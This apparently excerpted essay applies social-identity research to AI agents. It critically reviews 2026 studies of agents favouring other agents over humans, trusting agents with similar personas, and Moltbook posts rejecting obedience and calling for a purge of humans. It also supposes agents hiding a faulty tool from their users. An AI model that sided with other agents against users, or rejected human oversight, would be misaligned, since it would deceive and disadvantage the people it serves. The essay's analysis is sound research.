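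Tajfel and Turner report that, in several experiments, winning mattered more to participants than profit, but fairness also influenced their choices. In *Cooperative Participants Discriminate (Not Always)*, Blank (1997) used similar matrices with seven columns. In his standard condition, profit had a stronger pull than winning (1.1 against 0.7). On another matrix, which set fairness against both kinds of favouritism, fairness had a pull of 3.1 and favouritism had none. People in these experiments are generally much fairer than the choice of 7 and 1 would suggest.

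Even a boy who chooses 7 and 1 may not dislike the other group. He gives the out-group member less than he could have but takes nothing away, and perhaps he only wants his own group to get more than the other. But one of Tajfel and Turner's findings is harder to explain as generosity towards the in-group. When participants divided money between two out-group members, they gave away less in total than when they divided it between two in-group members, even though giving the out-group more would have cost the in-group nothing.

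### Other explanations for the favouritism

Perhaps the participants only did what they thought the experimenter wanted. They had to divide money between two strangers, knowing only which group each belonged to. Blank argues that people assume the information they are given is relevant. On this view, participants use the group labels because they can't think of another reason for the experimenter to mention them.

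To test this, he gave half of his participants another use for the labels. After every three matrices, they had to recall the points they had awarded and the recipients' groups. Favouritism was scored on a scale where 3 is fair and 6 is the strongest favouritism. The 24 people in the standard condition averaged 3.9, while the 24 with the memory task averaged 3.2, which was not significantly above 3.

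The experiment is not decisive, because the difference of 0.7 could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 0.44, judging by the t-values that Blank reports. The memory task may also have distracted people. On the matrix that tested fairness, those who had to remember their choices were less consistently fair and alternated between favouring their own group and the other one. Such inconsistency would lower the measured bias even if the labels seemed as relevant as before.

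Tajfel and Turner had already replied to earlier versions of the objection. They argued that few participants guessed what the researchers expected, and those who did guess didn't always act on it. Even if people were following a hint, someone would have to explain why merely mentioning groups suggests competition so much more readily than fairness or cooperation. This reply is reasonable for people but less helpful for language models, which may have read about the experiments.

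People may also favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them in return. Participants decide one another's payments but not their own. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (1993) removed this incentive by telling participants that they would receive a fixed sum, and the favouritism disappeared. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) combined the results of many experiments on cooperation and found a slight preference for the in-group even when its members could not return the favour, and a stronger one when they could. Identity may therefore have some effect of its own, but much of the favouritism probably comes from expecting something back.

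The theory's assumptions about self-regard have less support. If people discriminate to feel better about themselves, discrimination should raise their self-esteem, and people with low self-esteem should discriminate more. Mark Rubin and Miles Hewstone (1998) reviewed the research and found support for the first prediction but little for the second. Defenders reply that the theory concerns how people regard their group at that moment, while many of the studies measured how they regard themselves in general. That reply may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Tajfel's biographer, Rupert Brown, finds the theory frustratingly ambiguous in places.

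Hornsey (2008) points out in *Social Identity Theory* that, paradoxically, a theory about social context grew out of experiments that removed nearly all of it. This limits what the experiments can show about groups with a history, although the basic effect, in-group favouritism, has held up well. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes a 2025 study that found this favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied between them. In earlier studies, people discriminated more when researchers made them more aware of their group or emphasised loyalty and competition, and less when researchers emphasised equality.

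### Helping one's own without harming others

In 1906, the sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote that loyalty to one's group and contempt for outsiders develop together. The psychologist Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954. He thought people become attached to their own group first, and that this attachment can coexist with any attitude toward other groups, from mild liking to hatred. Brewer (1999) reviews the evidence in *The Psychology of Prejudice* and sides with Allport.

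Some of it comes from Brewer's own research with Donald Campbell on 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of the groups rated themselves as more trustworthy, friendly and honest than the others. If Sumner was right, the groups with the highest opinion of themselves should also have kept the greatest distance from outsiders, but the correlation between self-regard and distance was practically zero. One person Brewer and Campbell interviewed said, "we have our ways and they have their ways."

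Another test replaces rewards with punishments. Amélie Mummendey and colleagues (1992) had participants decide how long members of each group would have to listen to an unpleasant tone. Brewer reports that the usual bias practically disappeared, which is not what we would expect if favouritism came from ill will towards the out-group. Mummendey and Sabine Otten (1998) suggested that people think more carefully before they hurt someone, and that a meaningless label is not enough to justify it. The bias returned in some experiments, for instance among participants whose group was small and had low status.

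This difference between rewards and punishments may be less reliable than Brewer's account suggests. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which only a few studies confirmed it and others found no such difference.

Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) designed a game in which people can pay to help their own group and choose whether their help also harms the other group. Two groups of three play against each other. Each player receives ten tokens and can keep them or put them into either of two pools. The table shows the effect of one token, in units of money.

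| Use of one token | The player | Each of the two others in the group | Each of the three in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in the within-group pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Put it in the between-group pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |

A contribution to either pool costs the player one unit and gives each of the other two group members one unit. The only difference is that the between-group pool also takes three units from the other group. A player who contributes to it must therefore want to harm the other group, or at least to be further ahead of it.

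Almost all contributions went to the within-group pool. In some sessions, group members could talk among themselves before playing. They then contributed more to the within-group pool but no more to the between-group pool, so discussion made them more loyal to one another without making them more hostile to the other group.

Halevy, Bornstein and Ori Weisel later had the groups play repeatedly, half of them after a period of heightened conflict. Conflict fell significantly when people could help their own group without harming the other. When people can help their group only by hurting its rival, many who look aggressive may just be acting out of loyalty to their group.

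*"Ingroup Love" and "Outgroup Hate" in Intergroup Conflict Between Natural Groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) used the game with football fans and supporters of political parties, because groups formed in a laboratory have little reason to hate each other. These people were also mostly unwilling to harm the other side, except when it differed from their own on moral grounds. In another version of the game, players could help their own group with or without also helping the other one. Greater enmity between the groups did have an effect in this version, where people withheld help from rivals they would not have actively harmed.

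Favouritism can do a lot of damage without hatred. *With Malice Toward None* (2014) argues that helping members of an advantaged group produces unequal treatment at least as readily as harming members of a disadvantaged one. Brewer similarly describes subtle racism as a lack of sympathy and trust towards minorities more than strong dislike of them. Agents that warned one another about a faulty tool but did not tell their users would put those users at a disadvantage, even if none of them felt or expressed contempt.

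### What turns preference into hostility

Competition is the best-known cause of hostility between groups. In the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven to a camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups and kept them apart at first, so that each could form its own habits and friendships. The groups then competed for prizes in a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests. They insulted each other, burned a flag and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films didn't help. Relations improved after the staff arranged problems that the groups could only solve together, such as a blocked water supply.

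Tajfel and Turner note that the boys' hostility went beyond what could have helped them win. A group can win at tug-of-war without believing its opponents are bad people. Social identity theory can explain such disparagement as a way of making one's own group look better.

Critics of the study doubt that competition was the only cause. Billig (1976) pointed out that the adults were a third, more powerful group that decided when the boys would compete and when they would cooperate. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes an earlier camp, in 1953, that Sherif abandoned. The boys had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff tried to set the groups against each other, the boys grew suspicious of the staff and stayed on good terms with each other. Friendship doesn't always prevent hostility. Tajfel and Turner report that new friendships broke up quite easily in other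 camps of Sherif's. But Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer (1983) also found little hostility when patrols of scouts who already knew each other competed at camp.

People can also become hostile because they believe another group threatens them, whether or not it does. Brewer cites a study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing (1998). Those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes to Afrikaners, the group most closely associated with apartheid, but not to English-speaking whites or to whites in general. Strong identification seems to increase hostility mainly when people see a conflict with the other group.

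Naomi Struch and Shalom Schwartz (1989) asked residents of Jerusalem about ultra-Orthodox Jews. Residents who saw more conflict between the groups were more willing to support aggressive measures against ultra-Orthodox Jews, particularly if they identified strongly with their own religious group.

Brewer considers a group's belief in its own moral superiority especially dangerous. Most groups think their own members are nicer, if only because people tend to treat members of their own group better. A group can leave others to their customs as long as it, too, sees its customs as only its own, but once it sees them as moral rules that everyone must obey, outsiders who live differently start to look like bad people, and indifference can turn into contempt. The experiments offer some support for this. The out-group that Weisel and Böhm's participants were willing to harm was the one defined by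 moral differences, and in some of the studies reviewed by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, people discriminated more when the researchers described the out-group as immoral.

Working towards a shared goal brought the groups together at Robbers Cave, but it doesn't always have that effect. Brewer argues that when groups distrust each other, depending on each other can make relations worse, because each fears that the other will exploit it. She is more hopeful about societies where people belong to several overlapping groups. Two people who follow different religions may share a profession or support the same team, so no single division determines who is on whose side. Similarly, if an agent counts its user as part of its team, the division between AIs and humans might not determine whose side it is on.

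### From anger to contempt

People can be angry about what one group did to another even if they were not harmed personally. Diane Mackie, Thierry Devos and Eliot Smith (2000) ran three studies of such emotions, in which they drew people's attention to their membership of a group and measured or varied how much support that group seemed to have. People who thought their side was strong felt angrier at the out-group and were more inclined to confront or oppose it. The anger accounted for the link between feeling strong and wanting to act. A thread in which every reply agrees with a complaint could give its readers a similar impression of strength.

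The third of these studies measured contempt as well as anger. The two often occur together, but an angry person may want an apology, compensation or a change in behaviour from the other side, while someone who feels contempt has little reason to ask for any of these. A grievance therefore expresses something close to anger.

Agneta Fischer and Ira Roseman (2007) compared anger and contempt in relationships between individuals. Angry people were more likely to attack the other person at first, for example by shouting, but also more likely to reconcile later. Contemptuous people rejected and excluded the other person, even in the long run. An angry outburst can therefore look worse than a contemptuous remark, even though the relationship is more likely to recover from it.

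Fischer and Roseman also found that contempt can develop out of earlier anger at the same person. This was more likely when people were not close to the other person, felt unable to influence that person's behaviour, and blamed it on bad character. For example, someone whose flatmate never washes up may be angry for weeks because complaining still seems worthwhile. After enough failed complaints, they may decide that the flatmate is selfish, stop complaining and avoid him.

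In the case of the deleted notes, an agent might first object to one deletion. If the user keeps deleting notes and ignores its objections, the agent might conclude that this user is careless by nature. Contempt for humans in general requires the agent to generalize from one user to all of them, a step Fischer and Roseman did not study. Other agents' stories about their users could lead it to do so, as could a belief that humans are a single group with a shared character.

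Brewer notes that people tend to avoid those they hold in contempt, and that groups can despise each other for a long time without fighting as long as they keep apart. But the prospect of closer contact may be enough to start a conflict. Nicole Tausch and colleagues (2011) found that anger mainly predicted support for accepted forms of political protest, such as demonstrations, whereas contempt predicted support for more extreme action, including violence. This may be because angry people still expect the other side to listen, and so have more reason than contemptuous people to care what it thinks of their methods.

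## Whether agents form a "we" and turn it against humans

Some agents on Moltbook wrote as a "we" within days of the site's opening. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes an agent called DuckBot, who told the others, "We're all different flavors of the same thing." Another, Clawdzilla, wrote, "We are language in, language out." Neither sentence is hostile to humans. Brewer argued that people's attachment to their own group can coexist with any attitude towards outsiders, so an agent's "we" is not in itself evidence of how it regards or treats humans.

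### The experiment with 64 agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted Tajfel's experiment with schoolboys. They created 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. In one setting, they divided the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. (No humans took part.)

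As in Tajfel's version, each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a payment table. Column 7 gives both recipients equal points, and lower-numbered columns favour the recipient in the top row. When the recipients came from different groups, the in-group member was always in the top row. For comparison, the agents also divided points between two members of the same group, where unbiased choices should average about 7.

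The researchers used three tables, which differ in how much the out-group member loses when the in-group member gains. The first number in each pair is the in-group member's points.

| Table | Column 1 | Column 7 | Mean choice, other group are agents | Mean choice, other group are humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double cost (the other loses twice the gain) | 12 and −21 | 0 and 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal cost | 18 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
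| Half cost (the other loses half the gain) | 19 and −14 | −2 and −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the mean choices were between 6.47 and 7.05. In the equal-cost table, a mean choice of 4.17 gives the in-group member about 14.8 points and the out-group member about 9.2, instead of 12 each. Agents therefore clearly favoured their own group over another group of agents.

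Wang and colleagues report significance levels but no standardised effect sizes. If their standard errors are based on the 64 agents, the choices between groups differed from those within the agents' own group by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect by the usual conventions.

The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human, and the agents split the points about evenly. The means were within 0.2 columns of the comparison trials in all three tables.

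After each trial, the agents wrote themselves a note that they could use later. Favouritism among agents grew from the early trials to the late ones, and the researchers attribute this to the notes reinforcing it. The agents became more even-handed towards humans over time. When the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-cost table, the agents' choices flipped, so they were not simply favouring columns on the left.

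### Who "we" were in the experiment

The published profiles cast each agent as a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, an age and some interests, although the paper's title suggests a division between AIs and humans. Neither the profiles nor the task instructions identify the agent as an AI. So when agents in Group A favoured each other over agents in Group B, their "we" was a group of fictional pupils. One agent gave a member of its own group 19 points and a member of the other group −14, explaining that it wanted to support its classmate.

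Only the setting with humans had anything like the boundary between AIs and humans, and there the agents showed no favouritism. But Wang and colleagues found that favouritism could return when agents doubted that the others were really human. The shift ranged from 0.44 columns to more than the favouritism among agents. The paper reports even the smallest shift as highly significant, which is hard to reconcile with standard errors of about 0.2 unless the test compared each agent with itself.

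The researchers conclude that agents' restraint towards humans is fragile because it depends on who the agents believe they are dealing with. This could matter in practice, since an agent on the internet often can't tell. But if an agent wrongly takes a person for a character in a simulation, the person may lose out because of that mistake, not because the agent is knowingly discriminating against humans.

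### Favouring or harming

Wang and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as both in-group favouritism and out-group derogation, but their tables cannot show derogation. In Tajfel's matrix, helping the in-group member and beating the out-group member required opposite choices, whereas in these tables every gain for one group is a loss for the other. In the double-cost table, moving from column 7 to column 1 gives the in-group member 12 points instead of none and makes the out-group member lose 21. An agent trying only to help its own group would therefore make the same move as one trying only to hurt the other group.

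In the double-cost table, moving one column towards the in-group usually gives the in-group member 2 points and takes 4 from the out-group member. In the half-cost table, the same move usually gives the in-group member 4 points and takes only 2 from the out-group member. Agents moved almost twice as far in the half-cost table, which hints that they were mainly trying to help the in-group and were somewhat reluctant to harm the out-group.

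This is only a hint, because an agent that dislikes waste has an extra reason to avoid the fair column in the middle of the half-cost table. That column leaves both recipients with −2, a combined total of −4, while column 1 has a combined total of 5. But column 13, which favours the other recipient, also totals 5, so a dislike of waste alone would not give the agent a reason to choose one of these columns over the other.

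No choice in any of the tables requires the in-group to give something up in order to harm the other side. A better test would include one, as in this invented example:

| Choice | In-group member | Out-group member | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | Fairness |
| B | 14 | 12 | Helping the in-group at nobody's expense |
| C | 11 | 5 | Paying to harm the other side or to be further ahead |

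An agent that prefers its own group but has no ill will toward others should choose B. If agents chose C when the out-group member was human, that would be some evidence of derogation, though competitiveness could also explain it. Asking agents to allocate points to two out-group members would help rule out competitiveness, because giving them 5 points each instead of 12 would not benefit anyone in the agent's own group.

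The agents also had a selfish reason to favour their own group, because they were told that their final outcome depended on how others allocated points to them. Karp and Yamagishi had removed this incentive when they studied people, but Wang and colleagues did not. Hoping for favours in return can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agents could expect the same favours from their own group when the other group was human.

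### Acting out a famous experiment

GPT-4o-mini's training data very likely included descriptions of Tajfel's experiments, and the new version would be easy to recognise from its school pupils, arbitrary groups and table with 13 columns of points. In textbook accounts, participants favour their own group, so even a model with nothing like group loyalty would be likely to continue the text that way.

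Recognising Tajfel's experiment would not by itself explain why the favouritism vanished when the other group was human, since all of Tajfel's participants were human. But the model has also learned to be considerate to people, so it may act out the familiar result when it thinks nobody will suffer and stop when a real person might lose points. If it doubted that the others were human, it would no longer have that reason to stop. The results fit this explanation about as well as they fit genuine favouritism restrained by a norm of kindness to humans.

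Disguising the experiment could help separate the two. For example, agents could divide storage space between other agents whose session codes begin with different letters, using amounts that match none of the known tables. Another version could describe the original experiment but falsely claim that participants usually favoured the other group. If agents then favoured the other group too, they would be reproducing an expected result.

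To predict when agents will write hostile posts, it helps to know whether the posts come from loyalty to other agents or from a familiar script. If agents are following a script about machines rising against their makers, the posts should appear only in situations that resemble those stories, such as a forum where agents talk among themselves while humans watch. If agents are loyal to each other, that loyalty should also show in dull tasks that resemble no story.

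### Agents with assigned identities

In other experiments, researchers tell a model who it is. Two papers from 2024 report that models then reject the other side at least as strongly as they embrace their own. In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) had three models, including ChatGPT, rate statements about individualism and collectivism. The models received an individualist persona when working in English, German or French, and a collectivist one in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. On average, agreement with the opposing values fell three times as much as agreement with the persona's own values rose.

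In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rate political statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), with and without a party identity. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, compares each shift with the largest shift the scale allowed in that direction.

| Assigned identity | Statements | Before | After | Share of the possible shift |
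|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | −1.53 | 0.90 | 54% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2.43 | −0.54 | 55% |
| Democrat | Democratic | 2.43 | 2.84 | 72% |
| Democrat | Republican | −1.53 | −2.54 | 69% |

Relative to the room left on the rating scale, GPT-4o's shifts toward the in-group and against the out-group were about equal with both the Democratic and the Republican identity. With the Democratic identity, disagreement with Republican statements grew by about 1 point, while agreement with Democratic ones grew by only 0.4. But GPT-4o already agreed with the Democratic statements so much that its rating could rise by at most 0.57. The limits of the scale may also partly explain the factor of three in the study of cultural values.

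The prompts also supplied some of the opinions, such as the Republican persona's belief that government should provide fewer services. When Dong and colleagues used only the party label or only the description, the shifts were much smaller.

Neither paper shows favouritism or derogation in the strict sense, because the models rated opinions rather than people. Someone who adopts a group's values will usually reject the opposite values, but doesn't necessarily look down on the people who hold them. Similarly, an agent whose persona values independence for AIs may object to human oversight without thinking less of humans.

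### Trusting agents with a similar persona

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents treat one another's answers. An agent with a persona first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then saw the answers of two other agents, one with a similar persona and one with a different one, and answered again. In the main test, both agents' answers were wrong, and the analysis covered only questions the first agent had got right at first. Any preference between the two answers should therefore come from who gave them.

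All three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B) more often adopted a wrong answer when it came from the agent whose persona was more like their own. On a set of difficult exam questions, the gap was 0 to 4 percentage points when the other two agents' personas were about equally similar to the model's, and 20 to 36 points when they differed most in similarity. The preference largely disappeared when the models couldn't see the other agents' personas. The preference was stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate.

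This is favouritism, but probably not derogation. When GPT-4o saw only one other agent's wrong answer to the exam questions, its error rate rose by 20.1 points if that agent was similar and by 14.2 points if it was different. Contempt for the different agent might have led GPT-4o to ignore or even avoid that agent's answer, but GPT-4o often followed it.

Neglecting the answers of an agent with a different persona can still do harm. When the personas differed most, GPT-4o answered 52.8% of the exam questions correctly if both of the other agents were wrong. A correct answer from the different agent raised this only to 58.0%, while one from the similar agent raised it to 87.0%. If agents treated being an AI as a similarity in the same way, they might believe another agent's complaint about a user more readily than the user's own account. Lei and colleagues did not test this, but they found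 that telling the agent to judge answers by correctness rather than by who gave them reduced the bias more than two more elaborate remedies did.

An agent may also have had some reason to trust a similar persona. A software engineer could sensibly expect a data scientist to be better at a technical question than an artist. The researchers used many different personas, so differences in expertise should at least partly cancel out.

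### "We are", "they are" and a taste for machine text

Even without a persona, some language models write positively about "us" and negatively about "them". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". The "we" sentences tended to be more positive and the "they" sentences more negative. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing derogation, because an insulting sentence about "them" demeans somebody.

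A model can write "we" without demeaning humans. When it completes "We are", it will often write as a person would, for example about a family or a company, because most of its training text comes from people. Its "they" may be a rival team or an unhelpful bank. Such habits could make an agent write unkindly about humans once a thread has cast humans as "they", but the sentence completions do not show that agents separate themselves from humans on their own.

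Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that language models choosing between alternatives tended to prefer those described in text written by a model over those described by a person. If assistants choose products or job applicants this way, people who write their own text could lose out. The preference may only reflect the familiar style of the text, rather than favouritism towards AIs as a group. Showing such favouritism would require keeping the text the same and changing only the stated author. The finding also doesn't show that the models derogate the people whose text they passed over.

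### The first nine days on Moltbook

Forums show what agents write when no experimenter has assigned them to groups. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February 2026. They searched these for keywords representing ten themes, including tribal identity, friendliness to humans and hostility to humans.

Tribal-identity language was most common on the first two days, when agents were introducing themselves and it appeared in 47% to 67% of the content. From the fifth day on, it appeared in 14%. Average sentiment, where positive numbers mean a positive tone, fell from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours as the site grew.

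The fall in sentiment may look like agents turning sour, but it could have happened without any agent changing its tone. Suppose that 100 agents post with an average sentiment of 0.62, and 900 newcomers then join with an average of 0.04. If everyone posts equally often, the new average is

(100 × 0.62 + 900 × 0.04) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.10

Many early posts were greetings, which are usually cheerful, while many later ones were token-trading entries with no tone. Detecting a real change would require following the same agents over time. An average of 0.10 is still slightly positive, and it covers all subjects, not just humans.

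The data from the first days are also sparse. Zhang and colleagues count 149 agents on 30 January and over 27,000 by 5 February, but Moltbook's front page already showed over 32,000 on 30 January. The archive they used may therefore have missed much of the early activity, and part of the apparent change could come from more complete collection.

Sentiment was highest when tribal-identity language was most common, which gives no support to the idea that talk of a shared identity quickly makes agents hostile. It doesn't refute the idea either, since newcomers could have lowered both figures.

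### How keyword counts can mislead

Zhang and colleagues found 13,644 posts with pro-human language and 646 with anti-human language, a ratio of 21 to 1. The anti-human posts made up 0.47% of all posts. Ning Li's keyword count, described earlier, gave a similar 0.43% for the period before the outage. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both counts come from the same site in its first weeks and may share the same faults.

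Keyword matching ignores context, so a list of friendly phrases that includes "helping humans" could count "we should stop helping humans" as pro-human. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider much of the anti-human content satirical.

They also report that at least one cryptocurrency keyword appears in 55.5% of the posts, but point out that this figure is inflated by "MOLT", which is part of the site's name and occurs in 44,094 posts. A count of tribal language could be inflated in the same way if the keyword list contained "moltys", a name for the site's agents that could appear in any greeting.

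Errors matter most for rare things. Suppose that only 300 of the 137,485 posts were really anti-human and that the keywords found half of them. If the keywords also wrongly flagged 0.36% of all other posts, the total would be

150 + 0.0036 × 137,185 ≈ 644

This is almost the reported number, even though more than three quarters of the flagged posts would be false alarms. The count could also be too low, since politely contemptuous posts may contain none of the keywords. Checking a few hundred flagged posts by hand would reveal the false alarms, but finding the missed posts would take a much larger sample of unflagged ones.

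Anti-human posts were probably a small minority, even if the ratio of 21 pro-human posts to 1 anti-human post is imprecise. If half of the pro-human posts were miscounted and there were three times as many anti-human posts as the keywords found, pro-human posts would still outnumber anti-human ones by 3.5 to 1. The ratio doesn't show how much of the friendliness or hostility came from agents acting on their own, because people may have prompted or written many of the posts.

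Some openly hostile posts did get long threads. "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", by an agent named "evil", received 2,966 comments. According to Zhang and colleagues, 17% of the responses treated it as a legitimate philosophical position, though the agents who wrote them did not necessarily share it. Thread length is also a poor measure of how many agents agreed, because about half of all comments on the site were exact copies of other comments.

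### Talking about identity and talking as a group

An agent can write at length about its identity without thinking of itself as part of a group. Li and colleagues found that discussions of consciousness and identity on Moltbook often turned into declarations of sovereignty, in which agents contrasted programmed obedience with a will of their own. An agent that writes such a declaration is rejecting control, presumably by humans, and may be expressing a grievance, but it can want to make its own decisions without looking down on anyone.

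Zhang and colleagues compared how often agents used words such as "consciousness" and "autonomy" with how many other agents they interacted with. The quarter of agents that used these words most averaged 22 partners, the next quarter 35, and the quarter that used them least 18. Heavy use of identity words was therefore not a sign of close ties with other agents. But an agent can use these words about itself as well as about a group, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents that speak for a group are isolated.

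Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, looked specifically for "we agents". They used a language model to code Moltbook posts from 19 April to 3 May 2026. A post made what they call a strong identity claim if it spoke of AI agents as a group to which the writer belonged and also did at least two of the following:

- claimed that agents share a situation or fate
- distinguished agents from others, such as humans, AI companies or regulators
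- made a judgement about what agents are owed, obliged to do or threatened by

The main analysis covers 1,362 posts by 227 authors. Most were about outside events, such as court rulings, security breaches and new models, and 300 others served as a comparison. Only 78 posts made a strong claim. These came from 26 authors, two of whom wrote 44% of them. Strong claims were most common in posts about law and government, at 11.9% compared with 3.0% in the comparison posts, but a single author wrote almost half of those. When Cha and Kim accounted for who wrote each post, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

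Few agents in this sample spoke as a "we", and a handful of them wrote most of the posts that did. Cha and Kim compare this handful to the activists who shape how a social movement presents its cause. They also acknowledge the simpler possibility that a few busy accounts have prompts or training that make them write this way. The claims don't seem to have drawn much notice. Posts about outside events received more comments than others, but making a strong claim did not increase the number of comments.

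When agents did speak as a "we", they nearly always distinguished agents from someone else. Adding up Cha and Kim's figures, 73 of the 78 strong claims did so. The most common out-groups were AI companies, regulators and unspecified "humans". In 66 of the claims, agents appeared as a group under threat. People who feel threatened by another group are more likely to become hostile to it. But Cha and Kim did not measure hostility, and a protest against a company's decision may be no more than a grievance.

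The labels are uncertain, too. A second language model, Claude Sonnet, confirmed only 19 of 50 strong claims. If the same share held for all 78, about 30 would remain. The two models also agreed poorly on which claims involved a threat.

Cha and Kim excluded posts in which "we" meant an agent and its user. That was reasonable for their purpose, but those posts would be just as relevant to the question of hostility. When an agent writes "we finally fixed the server" about itself and its user, its "we" includes a human. If this use is more common than "we agents", a rise in first-person plurals could even be a sign of good relations between agents and humans.

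### The link nobody seems to have measured

No study seems to have checked whether the agents that speak as "we" are the ones that disparage humans. Cha and Kim coded group language but not hostility, while Zhang and colleagues counted both tribal and anti-human language but did not report how often the same agents used both. Suppose that someone combined the two measures for 1,000 agents and got these results:

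| | Disparage humans | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak as "we agents" | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Do not speak as "we agents" | 18 | 882 | 900 |

In this example, agents that speak as "we" would be five times as likely as other agents to disparage humans (10% compared with 2%). However, 18 of the 28 agents that disparage humans would never speak as "we". Group identity might contribute to contempt, but most of the contempt would occur without it.

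Even the fivefold difference would not show that the "we" came before the contempt. A line like "you are part of the machine uprising" in an owner's SOUL.md may produce both. A stronger study would check whether agents whose persona files stayed the same became more contemptuous after they began to write as "we". Persona files are usually private, so this would need the owners' cooperation or an experiment.

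It would also need far more agents than the existing data contain. At the hypothetical rate of 10%, only two or three of Cha and Kim's 26 authors would disparage humans. At the other agents' rate of 2%, at most one would, so a single unusual account could change the result.

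## What attention, memory and repeated contact do over weeks

On Moltbook, a hostile exchange usually ends after a reply or two, but it could still have lasting effects. Upvotes may bring a hostile post more readers and encourage its author to continue in the same tone. Agents may record the exchange in their memory files. Agents that follow each other for months may also start to write alike. The evidence on votes and memory comes from Moltbook's first weeks, and the evidence on long contact from a year of posts on Chirper.ai.

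### The most upvoted posts

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 44,411 posts from Moltbook's first five days, up to the end of January. The most popular posts were mostly about power and money. An agent called Shellraiser received 316,857 upvotes for a post that presented taking part in the site as loyalty and submission. A rival, KingMolt, claimed to be the agents' rightful ruler, and several popular posts advertised cryptocurrencies named after such figures.

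The popular post closest to hostility towards humans was "$SHIPYARD - We Did Not Come Here to Obey", with 104,895 upvotes. It rejects the role of a tool and calls on agents to organise, and its title includes the name of a crypto token.

Seven of the ten most upvoted posts were also among the ten most downvoted. Jiang and colleagues therefore call the top posts polarizing, but the overlap mostly reflects how visible these posts were, because a post that many agents see will collect more votes of both kinds. Downvotes were also rare, and Shellraiser's post received 1,294, or 0.4% of its votes.

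Upvotes are also a poor sign of agreement. By the end of January, only 12,684 agents had published a post or created a submolt, far fewer than the number of votes for Shellraiser. Agents that never posted may have cast some of those votes, but it is unlikely that every vote came from a separate agent that had read the post. Another widely upvoted post included an apology for tricking agents into voting for it.

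Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments on Moltbook had no upvotes, and that only 1,084 of 6.7 million had a downvote. An agent that outdoes the others in hostility deep in a thread will therefore seldom get upvotes or downvotes for it. This may change if the site's instructions to agents change. Upvoting became a step in the agents' checklist with the redesign around 1 March, after which the share of comments with upvotes rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

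### After an agent's most popular post

Votes could also change what an agent writes next. Feng and colleagues tested this on 9,214 agents that had a persona description, at least three posts and at least one upvote. They measured how similar in meaning each agent's posts were to its persona, before and after its most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71.0% of the agents moved away from their persona. The drop was more common among agents whose top post had more votes.

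Similarity to a persona measures only how far an agent has drifted from its starting point, not whether it has become more hostile. If an agent with the persona of a gardener starts writing about databases, its similarity falls just as it would if the agent started calling humans worthless. An agent with a hostile persona would become friendlier as it drifted.

It is also unclear whether the votes caused the drift, because similarity to the persona falls with time anyway. Feng and colleagues found that, among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity over all posts and comments fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. One likely reason is that many agents begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction resembles the persona. The introduction tends to be in the earlier part of an agent's history wherever that history is divided. A better test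 would also divide each history at a randomly chosen post and check whether similarity falls less.

Token trading may have contributed too. More than half of the month's posts were trading entries, which resemble hardly any persona, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. Suppose that an agent's ordinary posts stay at 0.345, that its trading entries score 0.10, and that these entries make up 36% of its later posts. Its average is then

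0.64 × 0.345 + 0.36 × 0.10 ≈ 0.26

which is the whole of the observed drop. If Feng and colleagues' comparison includes such entries, agents may have drifted from their personas simply by trading tokens.

Feng and colleagues also report that popular agents post more after a success. Among the agents with the most karma (the site's measure of approval), about 60% of posts came after the most upvoted one. The share fell to about 35% among agents in the middle of the ranking. These figures need a baseline. If the most upvoted of an agent's *n* posts could equally well be any of them, the expected share after it is

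(*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*

With three posts this is 33%, and with a hundred it is almost 50%. Chance could therefore explain the result for agents in the middle if they posted only three or four times. The 60% is slightly higher than chance predicts.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents learn from votes on their posts. They divided each agent's posts into successive blocks of ten and compared the best-rated 30% of each block with the worst-rated 30%. If agents learn from votes, the next ten posts should be closer in meaning to the best-rated ones, but on average they were not. The results were almost the same when the votes were shuffled at random, which suggests that an agent whose hostile post does well won't usually write more like it.

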